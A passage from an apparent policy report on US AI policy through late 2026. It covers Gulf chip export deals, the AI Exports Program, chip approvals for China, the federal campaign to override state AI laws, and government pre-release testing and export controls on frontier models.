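The large numbers of May 2025 did not immediately become shipments because companies still needed export licences. The Commerce Department approved the first big ones for the two state-backed companies that November, during the crown prince's visit to Washington. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that Commerce authorized up to 35,000 Nvidia chips each for Humain and G42, hours after Humain said it planned to buy 600,000. Humain's licence therefore covered less than 6% of its planned purchase.

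These approvals also allowed chips to go directly to Gulf companies. That is consistent with the terms Krishnan had described, because he had stressed only that Americans would run most of the chips.

The UAE gained much easier access to American AI chips on 9 July 2026, nine days after Krishnan left the government. The Commerce Department moved it into a group of countries, mostly NATO members and other allies, that need fewer licences. The UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating there, including Amazon and xAI, no longer need licences for AI chips, according to *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in Gulf Times. The UAE is the only country in the group that does not belong to the international agreements on export controls. Among Commerce's reasons for including it was Emirati help during the American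 and Israeli strikes on Iran.

When companies don't have to apply for a licence, officials lose a chance to stop a suspicious shipment before it leaves. Officials then have to rely more on the approved companies and on inspections afterwards.

Qatar reached its agreement on 23 November 2026. Through 2028, Commerce will authorize up to 100,000 advanced chips for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for American companies' data centres in Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which Trump has ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The deal has rules on physical access, remote access and customer identity checks, much like those Krishnan described eighteen months earlier. The announcement mentions Qatari investment in the United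 States but no megawatt-for-megawatt match, so Qatar seems to have followed only part of his template.

### The American AI Exports Program

The Gulf agreements were one-off deals between governments. Trump's July 2025 order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, was meant to make such sales routine. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to create the American AI Exports Program and invite proposals from industry-led consortia.

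Each group has to offer a "full-stack" package, which includes:

- chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for a particular use, such as health care, education or farming

A country that wants AI to help its hospitals read X-rays might get the chips from one American company, the data centre from another, the model from a third and the software that doctors use from a fourth. Without the programme, its health ministry would have to find these companies and make their products work together, or buy everything from Huawei. The programme is supposed to let the American companies make a single offer.

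The companies must also name the countries they want to sell to, explain who will build, own and run the data centres, and list the federal help they want, which can include loans, loan guarantees, insurance against political risks, feasibility studies and government investment in a project. A committee chaired by the secretary of state coordinates the finance. Companies must still obey export controls, and EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026) notes that any federal help is conditional, so being selected does not guarantee a company a loan.

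Trump told the Commerce Department to consult OSTP's director on the programme, which gave Krishnan's office a formal role in it. But Kratsios, not Krishnan, has said the idea grew out of his own experience. Krishnan's best-documented contribution is his speeches about spreading the American AI stack.

Progress was slow. Commerce chose the first 33 packages in mid-November 2026, almost sixteen months after the order. Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the selected groups would get priority in export reviews. Companies could apply for help with specific foreign deals only from 30 November, according to Sina's Chinese news report *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

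Commerce is also setting up an office to guide buyers and sellers. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) calls it the main national gateway for these exports.

The chief criticism is that the programme might subsidize sales that would happen anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued that the administration should use it as a tool of economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue without help. Nvidia, for example, can interest Abu Dhabi in its chips without a federal loan. Lending to a poorer country that is choosing between American and Chinese suppliers is a better use of public money, though riskier because the country is less likely to repay. The choice of 33 packages does not resolve the criticism, because it shows what companies are willing to offer but not who will buy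 it.

### Paris, Britain and India

Krishnan's first diplomatic trip was to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where he accompanied Vice President Vance. Vance warned European governments against excessive regulation, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Krishnan has spoken more about the angry ambassadors he met than about the declaration. He seems to have come home convinced that American restrictions were driving away customers in friendly countries.

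Britain was more receptive. On 18 September 2025, during a state visit, Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement to work together on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it. Krishnan had opened Andreessen Horowitz's London office, so he was a natural person to consult. But he spent the two days before the signing speaking at conferences in Washington, which suggests that he did any work on the deal from there.

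That December, newspapers reported that Washington had paused its commitments under the deal. American officials were frustrated that Britain had not given way in other trade disputes, including those over its tax on large digital companies and its food standards. The pause did not cancel the companies' own investments, but it showed a weakness in Krishnan's case for relying on American technology, because governments that plan around American cooperation may have to make concessions in other trade disputes to keep it.

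India hosted the next major summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Kratsios led the American delegation and rejected global governance of AI. Krishnan made his criticism of the European Union there. India was a sensible place to promote American chips because Biden's rule would have capped its purchases. No published agreement from these trips is credited mainly to Krishnan. He usually traveled in someone else's delegation, and his message hardly changed from Paris to New Delhi.

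### The separate dispute over China

Critics of selling chips to allies mostly argue about the conditions. Selling to China is much more divisive, and the AI Action Plan does not resolve the dispute. It recommends stronger enforcement of export controls but does not specify which chips companies may sell.

The administration changed its mind more than once about selling Nvidia's chips to China. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip for China, weak enough to stay within Biden's export limits. In April 2025 the government required a licence for it, which stopped sales. It reversed that decision in July, about a week before publishing the plan, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, for a 25% share.

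Supporters argue that China's dependence on American chips serves the United States. Chinese engineers who write software for Nvidia's chips have less reason to learn Huawei's, and Huawei loses both sales and the experience of serving those engineers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

This is Krishnan's Windows argument applied to a rival, where it works less well. China, unlike the UAE, has a chip industry to protect, and its government can order companies to use domestic chips whatever it costs them. Dependence also gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to cut off the supply, and taking a share of the sales gives it a reason not to.

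Opponents such as Amodei answer that a shortage of computing power is one of the main things holding Chinese developers back. More chips let them train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. Chinese developers get those benefits immediately, while any American leverage comes later and may never be used.

Krishnan supported the sales. In September 2025, he defended them mainly by arguing that the chips were old, weak and few compared with the million new ones Musk was planning to install.

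That defence was reasonable for the H20, but later decisions made it much weaker. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records for Nvidia and AMD chips. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million of them, and Commerce had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X, which were older than the best American chips but far better than the H20. The number approved was close to Musk's million.

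The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, while Krishnan was in office. The records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

The buyers' identities caused the most anger. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that some were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Commerce approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Inquisitr adds that the Pentagon listed some buyers only after Commerce had approved their licences, which makes those approvals easier to defend.

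Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a critic of the sales, calculated that more than 30% of the chips were for listed companies. Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026) quotes his posts on X, in which he pointed out that every application rated the risk of diversion as "low". He doubted that Commerce had reviewed the applications seriously. The uniform ratings support his suspicion but don't prove it, because several large, well-known buyers could all honestly get the same rating.

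McGuire also cited a report in The Information that Commerce had approved some H200 licences over the objections of the State, Energy and War departments. Commerce reportedly argued that the usual review by all four departments did not apply. If the report is right, Commerce had even more control over the decisions than Ball's remark to Statecraft implied. Krishnan defended the policy in public, but nothing in this coverage connects him with an individual licence.

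The plan asked for enforcement, but by several accounts it has gone badly. Former officials told CBS News that the Commerce Department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling (*Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Lutnick that America could not keep its lead if his agency "fails to enforce its own controls" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Tells Lutnick*, 2026). Cantwell is a political opponent and the officials have left, but Mast, a Republican, alleged that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts in its sales to China.

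### What has reached the Gulf

There is no reliable public total for chips delivered to the Gulf. The clearest figure comes from CairoScene's August report, *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). Aleria's expansion also includes a new data centre in the United States, the kind of investment Krishnan had promised, though it is unclear whether the agreement required it. In Saudi Arabia, Humain is serving customers with AMD systems, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

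| Country | Announced or authorized | Reported in operation |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5-gigawatt campus; up to 35,000 chips for G42 in November 2025; no licences for approved companies since July 2026 | 16,000 Nvidia chips at Aleria |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 chips for Humain in November 2025; about 27,000 more Nvidia processors planned from late 2026 | AMD systems at Humain, number unclear |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | None reported |

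Humain's 27,000 processors are part of a project of up to 84 megawatts, which Hancock says will start in the last quarter of 2026 and expand from mid-2027. With the same number of processors per megawatt, the full campus in Abu Dhabi would hold about 1.6 million, about 100 times the 16,000 at Aleria.

Krishnan presented the policy as a way to tie allies to American technology, but on paper it has allowed at least as many chips to go to China, America's main rival, as to the Gulf. Commerce has authorized about 370,000 chips for G42, Humain and Qatar, and it approved more than twice that number for China in six months. The comparison is rough, since the Gulf is getting newer chips and the UAE no longer needs licences for many of its purchases.

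### The chip rules in December 2026

The Commerce Department tightened its rules on selling AI chips abroad in November 2026, during a scandal at Nvidia. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive days earlier over relationships, including one with an associate at Megaspeed, a Chinese company. Megaspeed had made deals for $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Huang has since returned to his post, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

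The main change restricts renting chips as well as buying them. A Chinese company already needed a licence to import advanced chips, but it could rent the same ones in a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. Under the new rule, the exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will supply significant computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, its operator needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers less dangerous.

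Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if they report their activities. The administration therefore created its own list in the same document that eliminated Biden's groups. The new list covers five countries and sets no cap, whereas Biden's rule limited most of the world.

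The rule's authorship is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Commerce had evidently lost some of the freedom that Ball described a year earlier. By then, Krishnan had been out of government for more than four months.

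Direct sales to China remain possible with a licence. In June 2026, the government extended export controls beyond chips to an American AI model. Some members of Congress want to write tougher chip controls into the annual defence bill, and Hancock reports that the Nvidia scandal has given them new arguments. The November rule is in force on an interim basis, and the public can comment on it until mid-January 2027.

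## The attempt to override state AI laws

The AI Action Plan addresses state AI laws in a short passage in its innovation pillar. Under the plan, the government should not direct AI funding to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds" (quoted in Axios' *White House releases AI Action Plan*, 2025), but should respect states' rights to pass prudent laws.

The plan recommends that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) work with agencies to "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" and limit awards where a state's rules might make the money less effective, according to Route Fifty's *Trump’s AI Action Plan targets states with ‘burdensome’ regulations* (2025). For example, an agency choosing between two states for an AI training centre could mark down the one with stricter rules. The plan also recommends that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates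 broadcasting and telecoms, evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties, according to Loeb & Loeb's *What to Know About America’s AI Action Plan* (2025).

The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *White House AI Action Plan Seeks to Establish Dominance* (2025) that the plan does not endorse preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Less than five months later, Trump signed an order targeting state AI laws, and the following March the White House asked Congress to override some of them.

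### Two defeats in Congress

The campaign for preemption started before the plan. On 22 May 2025, the House passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, led the effort to keep a version of the clause in the Senate's bill. That version would have tied states' broadband money to obeying the moratorium, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*.

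Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress against it in May, and 17 Republican governors did so in June. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI* attributes the failure to last-minute hesitation by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. She had negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then withdrew her support.

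The moratorium had more support than the vote suggests. After Blackburn changed sides, its supporters had little to gain from voting to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

The White House published the plan three weeks later, and its passage on states was a retreat from what Republican leaders had just tried. Opponents told Route Fifty that it was the ten-year moratorium under another name. They exaggerated, since the plan threatened only some federal funding, but they were right that the administration had not given up on overriding state AI laws.

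Krishnan made the case publicly that September, telling Politico's summit, "We don't want California to set the rules for AI," Broadband Breakfast reported. The Hill's *‘We have no peers’* covered his remark alongside SB 53, a California bill awaiting the governor's signature. The bill requires developers of the largest models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it two weeks after Krishnan spoke.

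By November the administration was again seeking preemption through Congress. Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, were leading an effort to add it to the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Because Congress passes that bill every year, party leaders often use it for measures that would struggle to pass on their own. The attempt failed in early December, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Trump then turned to an executive order.

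The White House already had a draft order. It leaked in November and was delayed because many members of Congress, including Republicans, objected, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Populist Trump supporters failed in a last attempt to change the order, the 12 December issue of Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported.

### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. But Congress makes federal laws, and agencies can override state law only with powers that Congress has given them. An executive order only instructs federal officials, so Trump's order did not itself release companies from any Colorado or California law they already had to obey.

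EPIC's *The Record* (2025) quotes John Davisson, a lawyer at the privacy group, as saying that Trump's executive order did not "identify any legal authority" for the executive to preempt state laws. EPIC opposes the order, but Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025), written for the firm's clients, also says that only Congress can preempt state laws. Trump instead told agencies to use their existing powers to make state AI laws costly to keep or to get courts to strike them down.

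### The tools in the December order

The text of the order, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets a goal of "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". It gives these jobs to federal officials:

| Job | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to sue states | Attorney general | 10 January 2026 |
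| Publish a list of "onerous" state laws | Commerce secretary | 11 March 2026 |
| Set conditions on leftover broadband money | Commerce secretary | 11 March 2026 |
| Look for other grants that could carry conditions | All agencies | None |
| Explain when state laws conflict with the federal ban on deception | Federal Trade Commission | 11 March 2026 |
| Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | FCC | To start within 90 days of the Commerce list |

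The AI Litigation Task Force's only job is to challenge state AI laws. Its lawyers can sue a state in federal court, but the law stays in force unless a judge blocks it. The order suggests arguing that a state is unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce, or that its law conflicts with existing federal rules.

The argument about interstate commerce is weaker than it sounds, because most state laws on products affect companies elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. The 19 December issue of Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported that legal experts thought the order was unlikely to survive in court.

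The Commerce Department's list affects several of the other tools. It must include laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The task force can use the list to choose its targets, and states with listed laws can lose broadband money. The FCC does not have to start its work until Commerce publishes the list, so a delay there would also delay the FCC.

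The broadband money comes from BEAD, a $42 billion programme to connect homes without fast internet. The order covers only what is left after a state has paid for its connections. If Commerce allotted a state $500 million and the state needed $300 million to connect everyone, it would keep the $300 million but could lose the other $200 million because of an onerous AI law. The restriction applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and states could argue that Congress never attached such a condition to the programme.

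With other grants, agencies may be able to let a state keep an offending law it has already passed if the state signs a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money.

The administration also gave a role to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The administration reasons that a developer who makes a model give a false answer is deceiving customers, so the federal ban overrides any state law that requires false answers. Trump's example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to produce false results.

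The administration's argument is weakest in its claim that Colorado's law required false outputs. If a bank's model gave applicants from one ethnic group lower credit scores, and the bank changed the model to avoid breaking the law, the administration could call the new scores false. Colorado could answer that its law required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination but did not specify what score to give anyone. An FTC policy statement would not settle the dispute, because courts decide what the law means.

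An FCC standard would matter most for laws that rely on disclosure, like SB 53. If the commission adopted national reporting rules for AI models, it could argue that they override California's. But Congress gave the FCC power to regulate communications, and it is doubtful that this power extends to companies that develop AI models.

### The exceptions

The order says that the law Trump wants from Congress should not override certain state laws, including those on child safety, computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and how state governments buy and use AI. Morrison Foerster notes that the leaked draft put no such limits on the proposed law, so critics probably won at least these exemptions.

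These exceptions do not apply to the lawsuits, the list or the funding conditions. At the signing, Sacks promised broader protection than the order provides. "Kid safety, we're going to protect," he said, according to Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control*, a blog account written with help from an AI model but based on a published transcript. The administration can keep that promise, but nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law.

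### The framework sent to Congress

Trump also told Sacks and Kratsios to prepare a proposal for a federal law. The White House released it on 20 March 2026 as the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. According to the Wilson Center, the framework asked Congress to protect children, prevent censorship, train workers and expand "sandboxes", in which companies can test products under lighter rules. It also asked for a national AI standard that would override some state laws but leave states certain powers, including over child protection and their own purchases.

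The framework was a set of requests to Congress, which still had to write a bill. Yvette Clarke, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, called the framework "written by Big Tech, for Big Tech", as quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

### Krishnan's part

Krishnan's work on the December order is better documented than his work on most of the administration's AI policies. The Washington Post reported that he was one of the advisers involved in drafting it. Brady called him "instrumental in crafting" it, and the Revolving Door Project says he was involved in drafting both the order and the framework. These claims about drafting may not be independent, because Brady was writing about Krishnan's departure just after the Post had covered it, and the Project's profile came almost three months later.

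In the farewell post described in NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role*, Krishnan listed "helping develop" the order among the achievements he was proudest of. He had an obvious reason to list it, but the claim is modest, since "helping" allows that others may have done much of the work, and it fits what the reporters say.

Trump's remarks are much weaker evidence. He handed Krishnan a signing pen and said that "without him" AI matters would not function well. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) confirms that Krishnan's name came up at the ceremony. But presidents routinely give pens and compliments to people who attend signings, including some who had nothing to do with the text. Trump's praise shows that he knew and valued Krishnan, but it does not establish what Krishnan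 wrote.

Some biographical accounts say Trump named Krishnan as the leading figure behind the order, but the order's text suggests Sacks was. Six of its provisions either give Sacks work to do or require officials to consult him, and it does not mention Krishnan's post. Sacks probably promoted the order while Krishnan worked on its text, but nobody has said which of its tools were Krishnan's idea.

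Krishnan also pressed Congress to preempt state AI laws, alongside Sacks and Baasch, according to Axios. After the signing, Krishnan said the order would protect AI companies from "onerous state laws" and help America "dominate and lead in this AI race", according to the Revolving Door Project.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters mainly argue that differing state laws are expensive to follow, especially for small companies. A start-up with ten employees may not have a lawyer but could need advice on dozens of laws before selling a product nationwide. The Next Web (2026) counted fewer than 200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025.

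Most bills fail, however. States enacted 99 of the 635 bills from 2024, or about one in six. Trump's version of the argument was that companies would need "50 different approvals from 50 different states". But under California's SB 53, for example, developers must publish their safety plans and can release a model without the state's approval.

A second argument is that the largest states end up governing everyone else. California has passed 42 AI laws in a decade, more than any other state, according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*. Andrew Lokay, an analyst quoted by The Hill, said companies might apply California's rules everywhere because that would be simpler. Thierer complains in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are imposing their will on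 the whole country. Krishnan made the same objection, which is fair because people in Texas cannot vote for California's legislature.

But these two arguments partly conflict. If companies follow California's rules everywhere, they face much less of a patchwork than 50 different sets of rules would create. Thierer also says that the four states he cites account for almost a quarter of the bills, so more than three-quarters come from elsewhere.

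Supporters also cite the race with China and the history of the internet. Cruz said at the signing that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, and that President Clinton's light regulation had helped the American economy become more than 50% larger than Europe's. He credited both technology and the shale boom, but shale gas has nothing to do with internet rules, so by his own account only part of the difference could support his argument. Krishnan has also compared today's AI to the early internet, but the comparison depends on AI's risks being no greater than the internet's were, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

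### The case for the states

Opponents answer that Congress has passed no general AI law that could replace what states would lose. *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), a statement from California Governor Newsom's office, made this point and said the order would hurt states that protect children and older adults. Most of the statement attacks Trump and Sacks, whom it accuses of "running a con", but the worry about a gap is reasonable because no federal rule would automatically replace a state law that a court blocked.

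Attorneys general also have a reason to defend their own power, because they enforce state consumer laws and preemption would take cases away from them. But that enforcement role also means they hear from people harmed by AI products before most federal officials do.

Child safety groups helped defeat the moratorium by arguing that consumers would suffer most. Supporters of preemption have since made concessions to them, and both the order's exceptions and the framework would let states keep their child protection laws. The remaining dispute is over which laws count as child protection. For example, a general rule that chatbots must not encourage self-harm protects teenagers but also covers adults, so a company could claim that a federal standard overrides it.

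Republican opponents are the most awkward for the administration, because it cannot dismiss them as blue-state regulators. They see preemption as Washington overruling the voters of conservative states, and some also distrust large technology companies. The plan's promise to respect states' rights supports their case. Sacks replied in December that the administration would challenge only the "most onerous and excessive" laws. He told reporters he was unsure whether it would target California or New York, and called Colorado's law "probably the most excessive", Insurance Journal reported.

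In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had also contacted lawmakers in two Republican states, Nebraska and Tennessee, about Republican-sponsored AI bills. People familiar with the talks described this as pressure to weaken or abandon the bills. The White House needs no legal authority to make such calls, and a state legislator who wants the president's support may find them harder to ignore than a lawsuit.

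### State laws and federal bills in December 2026

In July 2026 the administration put forward a proposal against state AI laws it considered ideological. It used Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example, but the state had already repealed that law, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The repeal looks like a victory for Trump, but he was not solely responsible for it. Colorado had postponed the law in August 2025, months before he signed the order, because legislators already had doubts about it.

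The clearest court case concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the ban, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). As of 20 August, a federal judge was considering whether to suspend the law. The department's choice of case is surprising after what Sacks said about protecting children. The ban also protects adults, so it is not purely a child safety law, but it is hard to present as one of the country's most excessive AI regulations.

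In November the Justice Department created another AI task force, with a much broader job than suing states. It will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, including misuse of the technology (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

It is unclear whether any state has lost broadband money or other grants because of its AI laws. The threat could still have had an effect, since a legislature may drop a bill to avoid the risk without saying so.

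In November, by contrast, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, investigate harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws, despite Sacks's prediction in March that a bipartisan one could pass within months. The two main proposals since then would both regulate AI companies more than the 2025 moratorium did:

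- **The House draft.** On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.
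- **The Senate draft.** In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

The House draft is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium. A state could probably still regulate how an employer or a landlord uses AI, because such a law does not target model development. Even so, House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, but a safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the dangers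 of advanced AI.

The Senate draft is even further from the "minimally burdensome" standard in Trump's order, because a power to block models is one of the strictest forms of regulation. Supporters of preemption have evidently had to offer more federal regulation to attract votes. They may have to offer still more in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress.

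## Government access to AI models before release

Krishnan usually argued that the government should leave American AI developers alone. During his last three months in office, the administration arranged early access to several companies' new models, drove two of Anthropic's models off the market, and asked OpenAI to hold back another one.

The AI Action Plan had proposed a much milder approach, in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would run voluntary tests and check AI systems from hostile countries for back doors. The plan set no length for the tests and gave nobody the power to stop a release.

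### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in August 2024 under President Biden, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI had since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* cites the AI Action Plan as one reason for the changes, so this is one of the clearer cases of an agency acting on the plan.

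CAISI's testers look mainly at whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Developers often give them a version with weakened safeguards or none, because a public chatbot that refuses to write an attack program might still be capable of writing one. Experts from other agencies can take part, some of the work can happen in classified settings, and CAISI can test a model again after its release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

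The announcement mentions no fixed review period and no right to block a model. It refers to "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that a company could read CAISI's findings and release the model anyway. The administration did not disclose the agreements, so they could contain other conditions.

Constantin reported that the review lasts 30 days and that Krishnan "helped broker" the deals. She wrote on 7 June, five days after Trump signed an order that included a 30-day period, and may have confused that period with the length of the review. Her claim about Krishnan is plausible, since he was working on AI at the National Economic Council and knew the industry well, but no statement from CAISI or the three companies confirms it. NIST's announcement credits Lutnick's direction and quotes CAISI's director, Chris Fall, but doesn't mention Krishnan.

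### Mythos and the postponed order

By then officials had a particular model in mind, Anthropic's Mythos. The company had announced it in April but withheld it from general release because its hacking abilities were so strong. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what it could do to the financial system. Axios reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took his concerns seriously and helped reopen talks with Anthropic. Relations had been bad since at least February, when the War Department labelled the company a supply chain risk.

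The White House prepared an executive order on advanced AI, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May. He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Sacks had given up his post as czar two months earlier, so if this is right, he still had a lot of influence. Trump said he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), a personal newsletter.

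Trump signed a narrower version of the order on 2 June. According to TechTarget, the draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model, and the final order cut this to 30. It is unclear what Krishnan thought of either version.

The final text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave 60 days' work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it. The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could:

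- ask whether a model they are developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early

The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to its other trusted partners, though many accounts describe this as access 30 days before release. If a company planned to give those partners the model on 1 October and launch it publicly on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

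The order also moved the work away from CAISI, which the plan had put in the lead. Trump told the three agencies only to consult the Commerce Department and several other offices.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that he could not lawfully have created one without a supporting statute, and the order cites none. But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

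### Export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models without a licence. The ban applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which customers were foreign.

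The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a licence for something the published rules allow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly sends such "is-informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. This letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

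Lawyers also doubted that the law covers merely using a model. Export controls govern transfers of sensitive technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). When a customer in Paris asks Mythos a question, the model stays on a server and the customer receives only an answer, whereas an exported chip leaves the country.

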